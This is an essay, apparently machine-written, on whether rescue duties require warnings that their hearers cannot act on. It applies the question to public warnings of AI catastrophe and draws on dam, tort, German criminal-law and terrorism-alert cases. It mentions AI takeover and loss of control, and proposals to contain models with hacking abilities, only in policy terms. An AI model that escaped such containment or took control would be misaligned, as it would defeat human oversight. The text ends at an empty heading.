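# Must a warning help? The efficacy condition on rescue duties and warnings of AI catastrophe

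## What the efficacy condition says and why AI warnings test it

A rescue duty is a duty to help someone in serious danger when one can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Accounts of this duty usually include the efficacy condition, under which the duty can require an act only if the act would help or is likely enough to help. The condition raises few problems when the act is pulling a child out of a pond, but more when it is a warning, because a warning helps only through what people do after hearing it.

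Suppose an engineer learns that a dam is about to fail. If she telephones the village downstream tonight, the villagers can take the road into the hills before the water comes. Hardly anyone would deny that she owes them the call. Now suppose the people downstream are locked in a prison and the guards have fled with the keys. She can still telephone to warn them, but they cannot escape. It is much less clear that she owes them the call or, if she does, that her duty is one of rescue.

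Something close to both cases happened in Iraq in 2016, when a single warning addressed people who could escape a flood and people who might not be able to. Mosul Dam stands on gypsum, which dissolves in water, so crews must keep pumping grout into the ground beneath it. The jihadist group Islamic State seized the dam for two weeks in August 2014, and the pumping stopped. In late February 2016 the US embassy in Iraq published evacuation advice. *US warns of "Tsunami" if Mosul Dam Collapses*, in Iraq Business News, reproduced the embassy's advice that people in Mosul could probably avoid the first wave by moving at least six kilometres from the Tigris. Between 500,000 and 1.47 million people would probably die in a breach if they stayed. But Islamic State held or was contesting many of the districts in the path of the water, and The New Arab's report *US: 1.5 million Iraqis at risk if dam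 collapses* quotes the embassy as acknowledging that some residents might lack "freedom of movement sufficient to escape".

### The duty and where efficacy enters it

Four conditions recur in discussions of the duty to rescue: someone faces death or serious harm, the would-be rescuer knows this or has good reason to believe it, the rescuer is able to help, and the burden of helping is reasonable. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller takes a reasonable burden to be one significantly less than the harm the victim would otherwise suffer, but he doubts that anyone can be much more precise.

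The efficacy condition is contained in the words "able to help", which can mean able to take an action or able to achieve a result. The philosopher Frank Hindriks separates the two abilities. Under the familiar principle that "ought" implies "can", nobody has a duty to perform an action they cannot perform. In *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, Hindriks adds that an outcome can give someone a duty only if it is feasible for that person, given the circumstances and what other people are willing to do. The engineer can telephone the prison, so her call meets the first condition, but if nobody else can open the doors, the call cannot get anybody out and fails the second.

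Peter Singer's version of the duty is the best known. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) discussed refugees from the war and famine in East Bengal and argued that we ought to act whenever "it is in our power to prevent something bad from happening" and we need not give up anything of comparable moral importance. In his example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond but will get muddy clothes. Singer thinks it irrelevant how far away the victim is and how many other people could help. He still requires the power to prevent the harm, and accepts that his argument would not apply in a world with no bad events that we could prevent without sacrificing too much.

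But Singer counts a wide range of acts as using that power. He criticizes the public's response to Bengal partly because people gave too little money, and partly because they had not written to their members of parliament or demonstrated in the streets. A letter does not itself feed anyone, and Singer does not explain how writing one fits the principle. He can avoid the question in his main example because each extra pound sent to a relief fund prevents some suffering whatever other donors do.

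In 1908 James Barr Ames, the dean of Harvard Law School, proposed that the law punish, and require compensation from, anyone who failed to save another person from impending death or great bodily harm when he could have done so with little or no inconvenience. The rule applied only if the harm "follows as a consequence of his inaction", which is the efficacy condition. If a drowning victim would have died anyway, the death is not a consequence of the bystander's inaction, and the rule does not apply to the bystander, however callous he was. Linden, a retired Canadian judge who argues for a similar rule in *Toward Tort Liability for Bad Samaritans*, concedes that the common law of Canada and the United States still contains no general duty to assist a stranger. Ames's wording suits a court, which looks back at what happened, but it is less useful to a bystander who has to decide now whether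 to help.

Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, treats rescue as a duty of justice, meaning that the victim has a right to it and third parties may enforce it. Efficacy matters in two cases. When there is one rescuer, Miller follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that the victim's right creates an obligation only if the rescuer can carry out the rescue. When there are several, the group holds the duty together until some fair procedure divides it into tasks, and a bystander whose contribution would be redundant may end up with no task. Miller also ties the duty to physical closeness between rescuer and victim, and denies that it extends to problems like global poverty as easily as Singer supposes. Anyone who wants to apply the duty to a danger facing the whole world must answer that objection as well as the one about efficacy.

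### Three readings of the condition

Singer, Ames and Miller all want a rescue to be something that can work. There are at least three things this could mean.

- On the success reading, the act would in fact save the person, who lives if the agent acts and dies otherwise.
- On the likelihood reading, the agent has good reason, at the time of acting, to think that the act is likely enough to save the person.
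- On the contribution reading, the act would contribute to a rescue that needs other people too, even if no one participant settles the result.

Imagine a swimmer in trouble off a beach, in water too rough to swim in. A human chain of thirty people could reach him. Anna arrives to find twenty-nine people with their arms linked, shouting for one more. She can see that he will live if she joins. She has a duty to join on every reading of the efficacy condition.

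In a variant of this case, the swimmer also has an internal injury that will kill him within the hour whatever anyone does, and nobody on the beach could know it. On the success reading, Anna has no duty to join the chain, though she would naturally believe she did. On the likelihood reading, she has a duty to join and does wrong if she walks on. On the contribution reading, taken strictly, she has no duty, because there is no successful rescue for her to be part of.

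Now suppose there is no injury and forty people are already in the water. The chain may still break, since some of them are tiring, but one more person will almost certainly not make the difference. The success reading gives Anna no duty to join unless she happens to be the one who does make the difference. The likelihood reading gives her no duty either, by any ordinary standard of what is likely. On the contribution reading, she can still help, so she may still have a duty to do so.

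Julia Nefsky has done most to defend the idea behind that last verdict. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) argues that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Many people who vote in a large election think that their vote does something towards getting their candidate in, even though they don't expect it to decide the result. Nefsky thinks there is some truth in this. She does not conclude that every causal contribution helps, since some are superfluous. As Hindriks reports her test, an act is superfluous when the outcome could not fail for lack of acts of that kind. Anna's contribution to the chain is not superfluous while the chain might still break, but it would be once the swimmer was back on the sand.

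However, Nefsky argues that the obligation in such cases is "imperfect", meaning that it requires people to do their part enough of the time, but not on any particular occasion. That may be right for flying less, but it fits badly with rescue, where a particular swimmer needs help this afternoon. Someone who relies on the contribution reading to show that a particular warning is obligatory therefore needs more than Nefsky's account of helping.

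The readings also overlap more than the list suggests, because they differ on two separate questions. These are whether the facts or the agent's evidence should settle the matter, and whether the act has to secure the result by itself or can be a share in securing it. A formulation can go by evidence and also count shares, and two of the more careful ones do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* sets out an influential list of conditions on which a person's action must be both necessary and likely to prevent the loss, in each case "singly or collaboratively". Hindriks holds, more exactly, that a person has an obligation to contribute when the contribution raises the probability of the outcome enough, the outcome is probable enough overall, and the person has adequate reason to believe both. How much is "enough" varies with what is at stake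 and how burdensome the contribution is, and setting that threshold becomes a hard problem in its own right when the stakes are very large and the probabilities very small.

Some German case law bears on whether the efficacy condition depends on the facts or on the evidence. Germany, unlike most common-law countries, makes failure to assist in an emergency a crime, so its courts have had to decide whether the duty holds when help would do no good. The Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2000), held that a bystander must help even if hindsight shows that the victim was beyond saving from the start, and may withhold only help that is obviously useless at the outset. The BGH (2015) repeated the point and added that the duty ends when the victim dies.

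In a later case, according to FAU (2020), a case note from the university in Erlangen, a man went to his best friend's home and found a woman lying in the living room. He heard a short bubbling noise that he could not place. About an hour later she was dead, and the two men decided to bury her in the woods and report her missing. A regional court acquitted him of failing to assist, and the prosecution appealed successfully. The BGH (2020) held that whether there is an emergency depends on how the situation would have looked beforehand to an objective observer. The choice of reading matters here because, on the success reading, the man could have defended himself by showing that she would have died regardless.

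I think the German courts are right about this, at least for a duty meant to guide people as well as to assign blame, because nobody on the beach can know the outcome when deciding what to do.

A person deciding whether to issue a warning is in the same position, since the people who would hear it have not yet decided what to do. On the success reading, that person can learn only afterwards whether the duty existed, which is too late to guide the decision.

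### Direct and indirect help

A warning can help directly or indirectly. It helps directly when it lets the hearer do something alone to reduce their own risk, as with the Mosul resident who moves six kilometres from the river. It helps indirectly when it leads other people to reduce the danger. A resident whom Islamic State prevents from leaving gains nothing from advice to leave, but benefits as much as anyone if the warning leads somebody to repair the dam.

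Reuters reported in March 2016 that President Obama had sent Iraq's prime minister a confidential letter in January pleading for urgent action on the Mosul Dam, partly because a US Army Corps of Engineers study had found it less stable than previously believed. On March 2 Iraq signed a $296 million contract with the Italian firm Trevi to reinforce the dam. By June 2019, according to the US Army's *Mosul Dam Task Force celebrates mission completion* (2019), the joint project had pumped more than 40,000 cubic metres of grout under the dam and stabilised its foundation, though the grouting must continue indefinitely.

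It is uncertain how much of this the warnings achieved. A senior Iraqi official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the American assessment contributed to the decision to finalise the contract, but talks with Trevi had already gone on for months, and Reuters could not confirm what effect the letter had. The letter and the study went to people who could hire engineers. The public evacuation advice came out only days before the signing, and there is no sign that residents' reactions to it influenced the government. Mosul is therefore decent evidence that a warning can help people who cannot leave, but much weaker evidence that it helps to warn those people themselves.

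Helping through someone else is an ordinary part of rescue. Quebec's charter of rights, which Linden holds up as a model, requires everyone to aid a person whose life is in peril, either personally or by calling for aid. In one of Miller's examples, a strong swimmer on a beach watches a bather struggle and does nothing, while a woman beside him wants to help but cannot swim. Miller thinks she is permitted to threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if he will not go in. Hindriks goes further and argues that people can have a duty to mobilise others when too few are willing to act, if the chance of persuading them is good enough. In all these cases the intermediary is nearby or easy to identify, whereas a warning to the public depends on a longer and less certain series of responses.

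### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which AI systems cause an enormous number of deaths or leave humanity permanently unable to control its own future. Human extinction is the most extreme case. People disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. The question about rescue arises for anyone who thinks the danger is serious and wonders whether they must say so in public.

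People can do little to escape this kind of AI catastrophe, even if they are warned. Someone warned of a flood can go to higher ground, and someone warned of a faulty car can stop driving it. But giving up AI products does not protect anyone from a system that other people build and run, and moving house does not help against a pandemic that an AI system helped to design, or a loss of control that reaches every country. Stored food and water might see a household through a few weeks of failed infrastructure, but such precautions do almost nothing about the worse disasters that make the warning urgent.

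The warning could then help only indirectly. Members of the public who hear it can vote, contact officials, protest or campaign, and this political pressure may lead governments or companies to reduce the danger. Researchers and executives who hear it may change their own work. In the case of the prison below the dam, the people in danger can do nothing and any rescuers are elsewhere. By contrast, members of the public who hear a warning of AI catastrophe, including the warnings of September 2026, are themselves in danger and each have a very small share of the power to reduce it.

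There are three main positions on what follows for someone who could give such a warning:

- No rescue duty requires the warning, because its hearers cannot use it to protect themselves, although giving it may still be admirable or there may be some other reason to give it.
- A rescue duty can require the warning, because help that comes through voters, lawmakers, researchers or companies satisfies the efficacy condition as well as direct help does.
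- The duty to warn does not depend on helping at all, because it rests on something else, such as people's claim to know what threatens them or the speaker's complicity in creating the danger.

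## The view that no rescue duty requires a warning people cannot act on

Someone who denies that a rescue duty can require a public warning of AI catastrophe may argue that warnings protect people differently from physical rescues. Pulling a child out of a pond makes her safer whether or not she understands what is happening, but a warning only gives people knowledge, which makes them safer only if they can act on it. The prisoners below the failing dam cannot, so the telephone call leaves them just as likely to drown, and they spend their last hours afraid. Since a rescue duty is a duty to reduce someone's danger, it does not require the call.

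The fear matters to the argument because most other useless attempts at rescue do no harm. A rope that falls short does the drowning man no harm, so the person on the bank may as well throw it. A useless warning leaves its hearers worse off, so the usual reason for trying anyway does not apply.

Geoffrey Sommer of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, made the argument about an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction at a scientific meeting in Denver in 2003. According to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*, Sommer said that if people can do nothing about a warning, "there is no point in issuing a warning at all", and that "ignorance for the populace is bliss". He argued that panic and overreaction, by policymakers as well as the public, would add to a loss that nobody could reduce.

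The disaster sociologist Lee Clarke disagreed. He said that panic is very rare and credited its absence with limiting the casualties at the World Trade Center (Amos 2003, *Preparing for The Big One*). If he is right, Sommer overestimated the harm, but people who do not panic can still be distressed. The argument depends only on a warning causing distress without making anyone safer, not on whether frightened people become paralysed, which psychologists have studied experimentally.

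The view is also more modest than Sommer's remarks suggest. It claims only that a researcher who believes AI may kill everyone would not fail in a duty of rescue by keeping quiet. It does not forbid anyone to warn or permit lying to a person who asks.

### What a seller owes after the sale

American product law provides some of the best support for this view. A seller is more responsible for a dangerous product than a stranger is, because the seller put it into people's hands and took their money. If even sellers owe a warning only when the people who hear it can act on it, strangers presumably owe no more.

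The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential statements of US law called Restatements. In 1997 it adopted the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, and section 10 of that work covers warnings after a sale. Under section 10(b), a reasonable seller would give such a warning if four things are true:

- The seller is aware of a substantial danger from the product, or ought to be.
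- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
- The warning can be "effectively communicated to and acted on" by those people.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

In an ordinary case, the person warned can easily act on the warning. Someone riding on the back of a golf car who reads a warning there, for example, can get off. In 2006 Roderick Jenks fell off the back of a golf car at a New Hampshire racetrack and was seriously injured. The maker, Textron, had put its only notice about riding there on the dashboard, where it would not warn a person on the back. Three years earlier, the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal court let Jenks's wife argue at trial that Textron should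 have warned people after selling the car.

The third requirement helped decide a Minnesota case, *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018). A house fire in 2012 started in a ventilator with a motor made by McMillan Electric. About ten other ventilators with McMillan motors had already caught fire, and the company knew of the danger. But McMillan had sold the motors only to the firm that built the ventilators and had no record of who bought the 18,000 or so that reached American consumers. The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted section 10 and held that McMillan owed no warning, because it could neither identify the users nor reach them effectively.

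This supports the view less than the wording of section 10 suggests. McMillan had no duty to warn because it could not reach the homeowners, who could have switched off the ventilator if someone had told them about the fires. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court likewise emphasised identifying and reaching users when it adopted section 10 in *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001). Neither decision excused a seller on the ground that users could not have acted on a warning.

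The Institute's commentary addresses helpless users by limiting the duty to cases in which the recipients can reduce or prevent the harm. But the commentary, which the Superior Court of Pennsylvania reprinted in *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999), justifies this limit on financial grounds. Tracing customers years after a sale can be very expensive, and the drafters did not want to impose that expense when a warning would not help. They did not argue that a useless warning hurts the people who hear it.

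This weakens the analogy with AI. A well-known researcher who can get an interview on the evening news does not have to trace customers. She may face other burdens, such as losing her job. Those affect whether it is reasonable to expect her to warn people, but they do not show that she has a duty to do so only if her hearers can protect themselves.

### Help that is plainly useless

Section 323c of the German Criminal Code comes closer to a pure rescue duty because it binds strangers. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* quotes the opening of the provision, which covers accidents and common danger or distress. A person commits the offence by failing to help when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected in the circumstances.

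The courts deal with futility mainly under the word "necessary", and they accept it as an excuse only within narrow limits. In a 2000 case, the BGH said that people may withhold help only if it is obviously useless. An attacker had struck the victim 40 to 50 times, and the trial court found that the victim had practically no chance of survival, even with prompt medical care. The defendant heard the victim gasping, thought he needed a doctor, and left. The BGH upheld the conviction for failing to help.

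In 2015 the BGH acquitted a man who had not gone for help after another man kicked their host in a one-room flat. The defendant was extremely drunk, had an open wound on his leg and owned no mobile phone, and the host might have died before the defendant could reach a neighbour. The court reasoned that the duty to rescue applies only while help is still possible, and it allowed for the time anyone would need to recover from the shock.

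German law accepts the principle this view needs, that nobody has to attempt a rescue that plainly cannot work, but the exemption is narrow. A bystander must call an ambulance even for a man who will almost certainly die, so a speaker who kept quiet about AI because she doubted that voters would respond could not rely on the exemption.

A defender of the view can reply that an ambulance is the right kind of help for an injured man, however poor his chances, while a warning is the wrong kind of help for someone who cannot escape. The speaker can know this in advance, since a household clearly cannot shelter from an AI system that has spread to every country. This reply works if only what each hearer can do alone counts. If the warning might also lead other people to reduce the danger, it is no longer obviously useless.

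### Results and alerts that people can use

Doctors face a version of the problem when they sequence a patient's genes. A laboratory looking for the cause of one illness can also find a raised risk of another, either by chance or by checking for it deliberately. Geneticists call these results secondary findings, and *Genomes in clinical care* reports them in about 3 per cent of patients.

The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics publishes a list of genes that laboratories should check for such findings. The list had 57 genes in 2013 and 81 by 2023. According to *Medically Actionable Secondary Findings from Whole-Exome Sequencing (WES) Data*, the criteria include a high probability that the variant will cause disease, a long period before serious symptoms, and available prevention or treatment. Geneticists call a finding that meets the last criterion "actionable". France's society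 for predictive medicine sorts genes into three classes by risk and actionability, and recommends routine reporting only for the most actionable. *Reporting practices for secondary findings among ERN GENTURIS member institutions* notes that both bodies advise against reporting findings of limited clinical use.

The practice supports the view because doctors owe their patients far more than strangers owe each other, and still do not volunteer every piece of bad news, partly because nobody can predict how a patient will take it. But the lists govern what a laboratory should routinely look for and report, so they do not settle what a doctor should tell a patient who asks about a particular disease.

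Patients can also choose whether to be told. The American guidelines let them opt out, and *Genomes in clinical care* describes asking them to opt in after counselling. A public warning reaches people who would have refused it as well as those who would welcome it, and this difference favours the defender.

Terrorism alerts are a closer comparison, since they do go to everyone. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government created a five-colour scale, from green for low risk to red for severe risk. Shapiro and Cohen (2007) found in *Color Bind* that the level had never gone below yellow, the middle colour, and had risen to orange eight times. An orange alert in May 2003 named possible targets including nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges and banks, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller identification.

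The security writer Bruce Schneier had criticised the alerts almost from the start. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, he contrasts them with hurricane warnings, which tell people to board up their windows and eventually end. He argued that because the colours gave people nothing to do, they caused fear and then led people to ignore later alerts. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano made a similar complaint when she abolished the system in January 2011, saying that the colour announcements too often came with "little practical information" (*Napolitano announces end of color coded U.S. security alerts*). The replacement alerts would summarise the threat, recommend steps for the public, and carry an end date.

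Clear instructions might not have saved the alert system, though, because many people distrusted it. Shapiro and Cohen agree that an alert system exists to get people to take costly protective measures, but they attribute this one's failure to lost trust as well as vagueness. In an August 2004 survey, 38 per cent of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reported that a task force had found indifference at best and, at worst, a "disturbing lack of public confidence".

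The replacement had the opposite problem. By December 2015, the Department of Homeland Security had never issued an alert under it, according to a DHS fact sheet. WGBH's *U.S. will launch new national alert system for terrorist threats* (2015) reported that Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, said the system set too high a bar by requiring a specific, credible threat. He added a category for more general warnings, the bulletin, and CBS News (2015) reported that no specific threat prompted the first one.

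Johnson objected to how much the government had to know, not to giving people practical advice. Even so, four years after abolishing the colours partly because they were vague, the government wanted a way to tell the public about a danger with no known place or date.

### Whether the maker goes free

Even if a maker owes no warning to people who can do nothing about a product's danger, it may still owe them a safer design, because product law treats design as a separate matter. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson 1998) explains that a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. This definition does not depend on whether the victims could have acted on a warning.

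Under the Institute's commentary, a seller who learns that a product was already defective when sold generally remains liable for the harm, even after reasonable efforts to warn. The Minnesota court likewise treated the warning claim against McMillan separately from the others. It threw out the claim that the company should have warned homeowners, but let the claims for product liability, negligence and breach of warranty go back to the lower court.

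The duty to recall is more limited. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The fact that a warning would be useless therefore does not by itself create a duty to recall under American law. If nobody could have known of the danger at the time of sale and users cannot act on a warning, the maker may escape liability under all these rules.

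A defender of this view can welcome most of this. The law makes whoever can remove the danger mainly responsible for removing it. Applied to AI, the principle would require a company to make its system safe or not release it. A company that told the world its next model might kill everyone, and then built it anyway, would have done very little for the people it warned.

But only people who control the design can change it. An engineer whose managers have overruled her cannot, and an academic outside the company never could. All they can do is tell somebody. The defender has to conclude either that they owe nothing or that they owe a warning to people who can change the design. The second answer is much more plausible, but it accepts that a warning can be part of a rescue when someone other than the people in danger acts on it.

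### What a person can do with bad news

People who cannot escape a danger may still be able to change how they live because of it. A woman who learns that she will develop an untreatable illness at fifty might have children earlier or decide against having them. She might travel while she can, make a will, or call a brother she has not spoken to for years. *Clinical exome-based panel testing for medically actionable secondary findings* mentions a related case, in which people who carry one copy of a gene for a recessive disease may use that knowledge when making decisions about children.

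Clarke told the Denver meeting that he would certainly want to know about the asteroid. With a month's notice, most people would presumably rather spend the time with their families than at work. Sommer was therefore wrong that an unusable warning has no point, because it can be worth having even if it saves nobody.

The claim that such a warning would only frighten people is also too simple. *Living with a recalled implant* reports interviews with patients who had learned that the manufacturer was recalling their model of artificial hip. Most worried at first about another operation or becoming ill, but felt reassured once the hospital told them more. Three never worried. These patients are only partly comparable to people who hear an AI warning, because a surgeon could replace the implant if it failed, and knowing this helped reassure them. Still, the interviews show that the initial fright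 may not last and that what people hear next can matter a good deal.

The defender has two replies. One is that farewells and changed plans are valuable but are not rescue. A man who makes peace with his brother before the asteroid lands is in as much danger as before. If someone owed him the news, the duty must have had another source, such as friendship or a right to know what threatens him. This seems correct, so the private value of knowing cannot by itself refute a view about rescue duties, though it can still make silence wrong.

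The other reply concerns false alarms, whose social harm Sommer (2004) examined in his study of the asteroid threat. Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid for long enough can give a date for the impact, whereas people who warn about AI usually give a probability spread over many years, and they disagree about how large it is. Someone who leaves university and spends her savings because of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe will probably survive and regret it.

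That is a good reason to state the probability and the doubts about it. It is a weaker reason for silence, because people can make smaller changes in response to smaller risks. For example, they can stop postponing a visit without emptying their savings. The value of such changes will vary greatly from person to person, and a speaker addressing millions of people cannot know beforehand who would rather not hear.

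### Alone or together

The most serious difficulty for the view is the meaning of "cannot act". In 1993 a valve burst on an industrial freezer at the Pennsylvania food plant where Angela DeSantis worked, and she died from inhaling the ammonia that escaped. Other manufacturers had by then begun fitting a device that made such accidents less likely. Her employer could have fitted one to its freezer, though DeSantis herself could not.

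Her mother sued the freezer's maker, Frick, for failing to warn the plant. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania declined to adopt section 10 and ruled for Frick. It added that the claim would have failed under section 10 anyway, partly because the freezer was almost thirty years old and a fire had destroyed most of Frick's customer records. Judge Hester dissented and would have held that Frick had a duty to warn the employer.

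Neither the majority nor Hester suggested that a warning would have been pointless because DeSantis herself could not act on it. The Institute's commentary also allows a warning to go to people other than the original buyers, so long as they can reduce the risk effectively. Anyone who cites section 10 in support of the view has to accept that the section requires somebody to be able to use the warning, but not necessarily the person in danger.

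Terrorism alerts are also meant for more than self-protection. In the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), Napolitano promised advice on how people could protect themselves and help to prevent an attack. In her speech she cited a study finding that observations by the police or the public had helped to stop more than 80 per cent of foiled plots between 1999 and 2009. The figure combines the two groups, so it does not show how much the public contributed. Her use of it shows that the government wanted people to report suspicious behaviour for everyone's benefit.

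Even Sommer's argument depends on what people can do together, because he assumed that nobody could intercept the asteroid. Clark Chapman, an asteroid scientist at the same meeting, thought that engineers could push one off course given enough time, though a comet might arrive too soon. No individual can deflect an asteroid, but if a space agency can, Sommer's reason for secrecy no longer holds. An AI catastrophe is more like an asteroid that somebody can deflect, because it would come from systems that people choose to build. Anyone who extends Sommer's argument to AI would have to show that nobody who hears the warning can influence whether they are built.

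The defender can accept all this and still distinguish warning the people in danger from calling for rescuers. Frick's warning should have gone to the plant's managers, and an astronomer should telephone the space agency. Neither has to tell everyone who might die. President Obama's letter about the Mosul Dam went to a prime minister who could hire engineers, and it did not need to alarm the people of Mosul. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe could write to regulators and company boards, and so fulfil whatever duty of rescue she has without speaking publicly.

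This is the version of the view most worth defending, and it is right about many cases. But it depends on the officials and executives acting once they know. If they have heard the warning and done too little, a public warning may be the only remaining way to change their minds, and the researcher can no longer say that she has called the rescuers. The defender may answer that one voter has so little influence that she is as powerless as the prisoners below the dam. But voters can change a law by acting together, which would not help the prisoners stop the water.

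## The view that help through other people satisfies the condition

A woman who sees a stranger collapse in the street and calls an ambulance has done her part in rescuing him, even though the paramedics do the medical work. The second position holds that a public warning of AI catastrophe can be a rescue in the same sense. The people who hear it cannot protect themselves individually, but some of them can reduce the danger for everyone, and the speaker is asking them to.

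The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who can get help to a person in serious danger at reasonable cost has a duty to do so, even if other people must do the saving.
2. Voters, lawmakers, researchers and companies can together reduce the danger of an AI catastrophe.
3. A public warning is likely enough to lead them to reduce it, or would contribute to their doing so.
4. Some speakers can give such a warning at reasonable cost.
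5. Those speakers therefore have a duty to give it.

Hardly anyone rejects the first premise when the help is an ambulance, but people are less sure about it when the help has to come from millions of strangers who have not agreed to respond. The third premise is also open to dispute, but how likely the help must be is a separate question from whether such help counts at all.

### Summoning help as rescue

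Some American states impose narrow duties to assist strangers, which a bystander can sometimes fulfil with a telephone call. The Washington State Legislature's *Failing to summon assistance* (2005) makes it an offence to be present at a crime, know that the victim is badly hurt and needs assistance, and not call for any. The offence applies only if the bystander "could reasonably summon assistance for the person in need" without endangering himself or neglecting an important duty to someone else. The legal scholar Kaufman lists it as a misdemeanour in *Failing to Summon Assistance*.

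The bystander does not have to bandage anyone, and the prosecution does not have to prove that an ambulance would have arrived in time. Ames's proposed rule, by contrast, applied only if the harm resulted from the bystander's inaction.

In Wisconsin, a person who knows that a crime is under way and that a victim faces bodily harm "shall summon law enforcement officers or other assistance or shall provide assistance". The legislature thus treats calling for help and giving it as two ways to fulfil one duty. It also distinguishes both from reporting a crime. Private detectives must promptly notify the police of crimes they come across, but if there is a victim they may summon or provide help first.

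One telephone call often both summons help and reports the crime, so the difference is easy to miss. Kaufman's *Duty of witness of offense against child or any violent offense* reproduces another Washington law, which requires witnesses of violent crimes to notify a prosecutor, the police, medical services or other officials. A prosecutor can charge the attacker but cannot stop the victim's bleeding. So to call a warning about AI a rescue, a speaker has to address it to somebody who could reduce the danger, because merely putting the danger on record is not enough.

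These laws differ greatly from the AI case in other respects. They concern a crime against a particular victim, and the person who answers the telephone is employed to send help. Both states also excuse a bystander when somebody else is already calling. Many people have already warned about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal. If the same excuse applies to warnings about AI, nobody else has to give one.

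A second call for an ambulance to the same accident usually adds nothing, because the operator believes the first caller and knows what to do. Warnings about AI have to persuade people, and the number of experts who agree is part of the evidence. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. According to its introduction, the organisers wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each new expert who signs adds a little to that common knowledge.

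The additions get smaller, though. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaigning organisation, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About a month later it had 108,738 signatures, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. The next member of the public to sign is like the fifth person at a road accident to phone for help. The exception in the Washington and Wisconsin laws fits her case, but not that of an engineer who has seen something that none of the signatories knows about.

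### From the warning to a smaller danger

For a public warning to help through politics, people must hear it, believe it, and press officials or companies. Those officials or companies must then change the rules or their own conduct in a way that makes a catastrophe less likely.

The public is harder to convince than an emergency operator, because the public also hears from people who deny the danger. Hinton estimates that AI has a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within the next few decades. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that the figure had no basis in science and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing out a serious risk and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

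The bus example is a good reply to Huang, because people do act on risks well short of certainty. But it doesn't match the position of someone who hears a warning about AI. A passenger who hears that a bus may crash can protect himself by not boarding, whereas no one can opt out of the risk from AI. A warning about AI therefore helps only if enough of the people who hear it can get AI developers to slow down.

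People can believe the warning without pressing for change. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety reported polling in which about two in three American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until it was proven safe and controllable. Someone who gives a pollster that answer may never raise the matter with a representative, or may care more about taxes and vote for a candidate who disagrees.

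People who do press for action need something to ask for. In 2023 Hinton contrasted AI with climate change, where people could "just stop burning carbon", and said that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (both quoted in Fortune, 2023). By October 2026 he had more definite proposals. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he supports an approval system like the US one for new drugs, in which a company must give independent assessors evidence that its product is safe before releasing it. Constantin reports that in the same month Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other scientists called for a global organisation that would write rules for containing models with hacking abilities and keep a register of containment failures. Containment here means keeping a model inside the systems where its developers intend it to run.

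This makes the later warnings better calls for help. A hiker who shouts from a mountain may get somebody to look for him, but he is much more likely to be found if he gives his position. A speaker who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe but has no idea what anyone should do about it has a weaker case for calling her warning a rescue. She could still be calling for people to work out a remedy, as an early warning about an unknown disease might lead doctors to study it.

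Even a new law might not reduce the danger, and it could make matters worse if it slows careful companies in one country while reckless ones elsewhere carry on. Hinton said in 2023 that competition between companies, or between countries such as the United States and China, made the development of AI inevitable. But MIT Sloan also quotes him as saying that "we're all in the same boat" and ought to be able to cooperate to stop a takeover. Both remarks are reasonable, because a shared danger gives every government a reason to want limits, but each may still hope that only the others will have to accept them.

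The steps need not come in a fixed order. A company that expects a law next year may change its practices this year, and an official may act on a warning before most voters have heard of it. A warning can also work more directly through researchers, who can change their own work without waiting for a vote.

When someone falls ill on an aeroplane, the crew ask over the loudspeaker whether there is a doctor on board. Nearly everyone who hears can do nothing, but the crew ask everyone because they do not know where a doctor might be sitting. A public warning about AI may likewise reach a mathematician or a security engineer who had never considered working on the problem. In November 2026 Hinton told the Channel 4 journalist Kennedy that people could still do many things to prevent extinction but were putting far too little effort into finding out how to live alongside superintelligent AI (*‘Godfather’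 of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy 2026). If he is right, recruiting one able researcher could be a real contribution.

The work of someone recruited by a warning could also add to the danger. Hinton asked Kennedy whether someone who is worried should join a company such as Anthropic, in the hope that a company more concerned with safety gets there first, or try to slow everybody down. Hinton prefers slowing down. A researcher who hears the same warning and joins Anthropic may make its models safer, but may also help it build more powerful ones sooner. Whether the warning has helped depends on which effect is larger, and the speaker does not control that.

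### What people can do together

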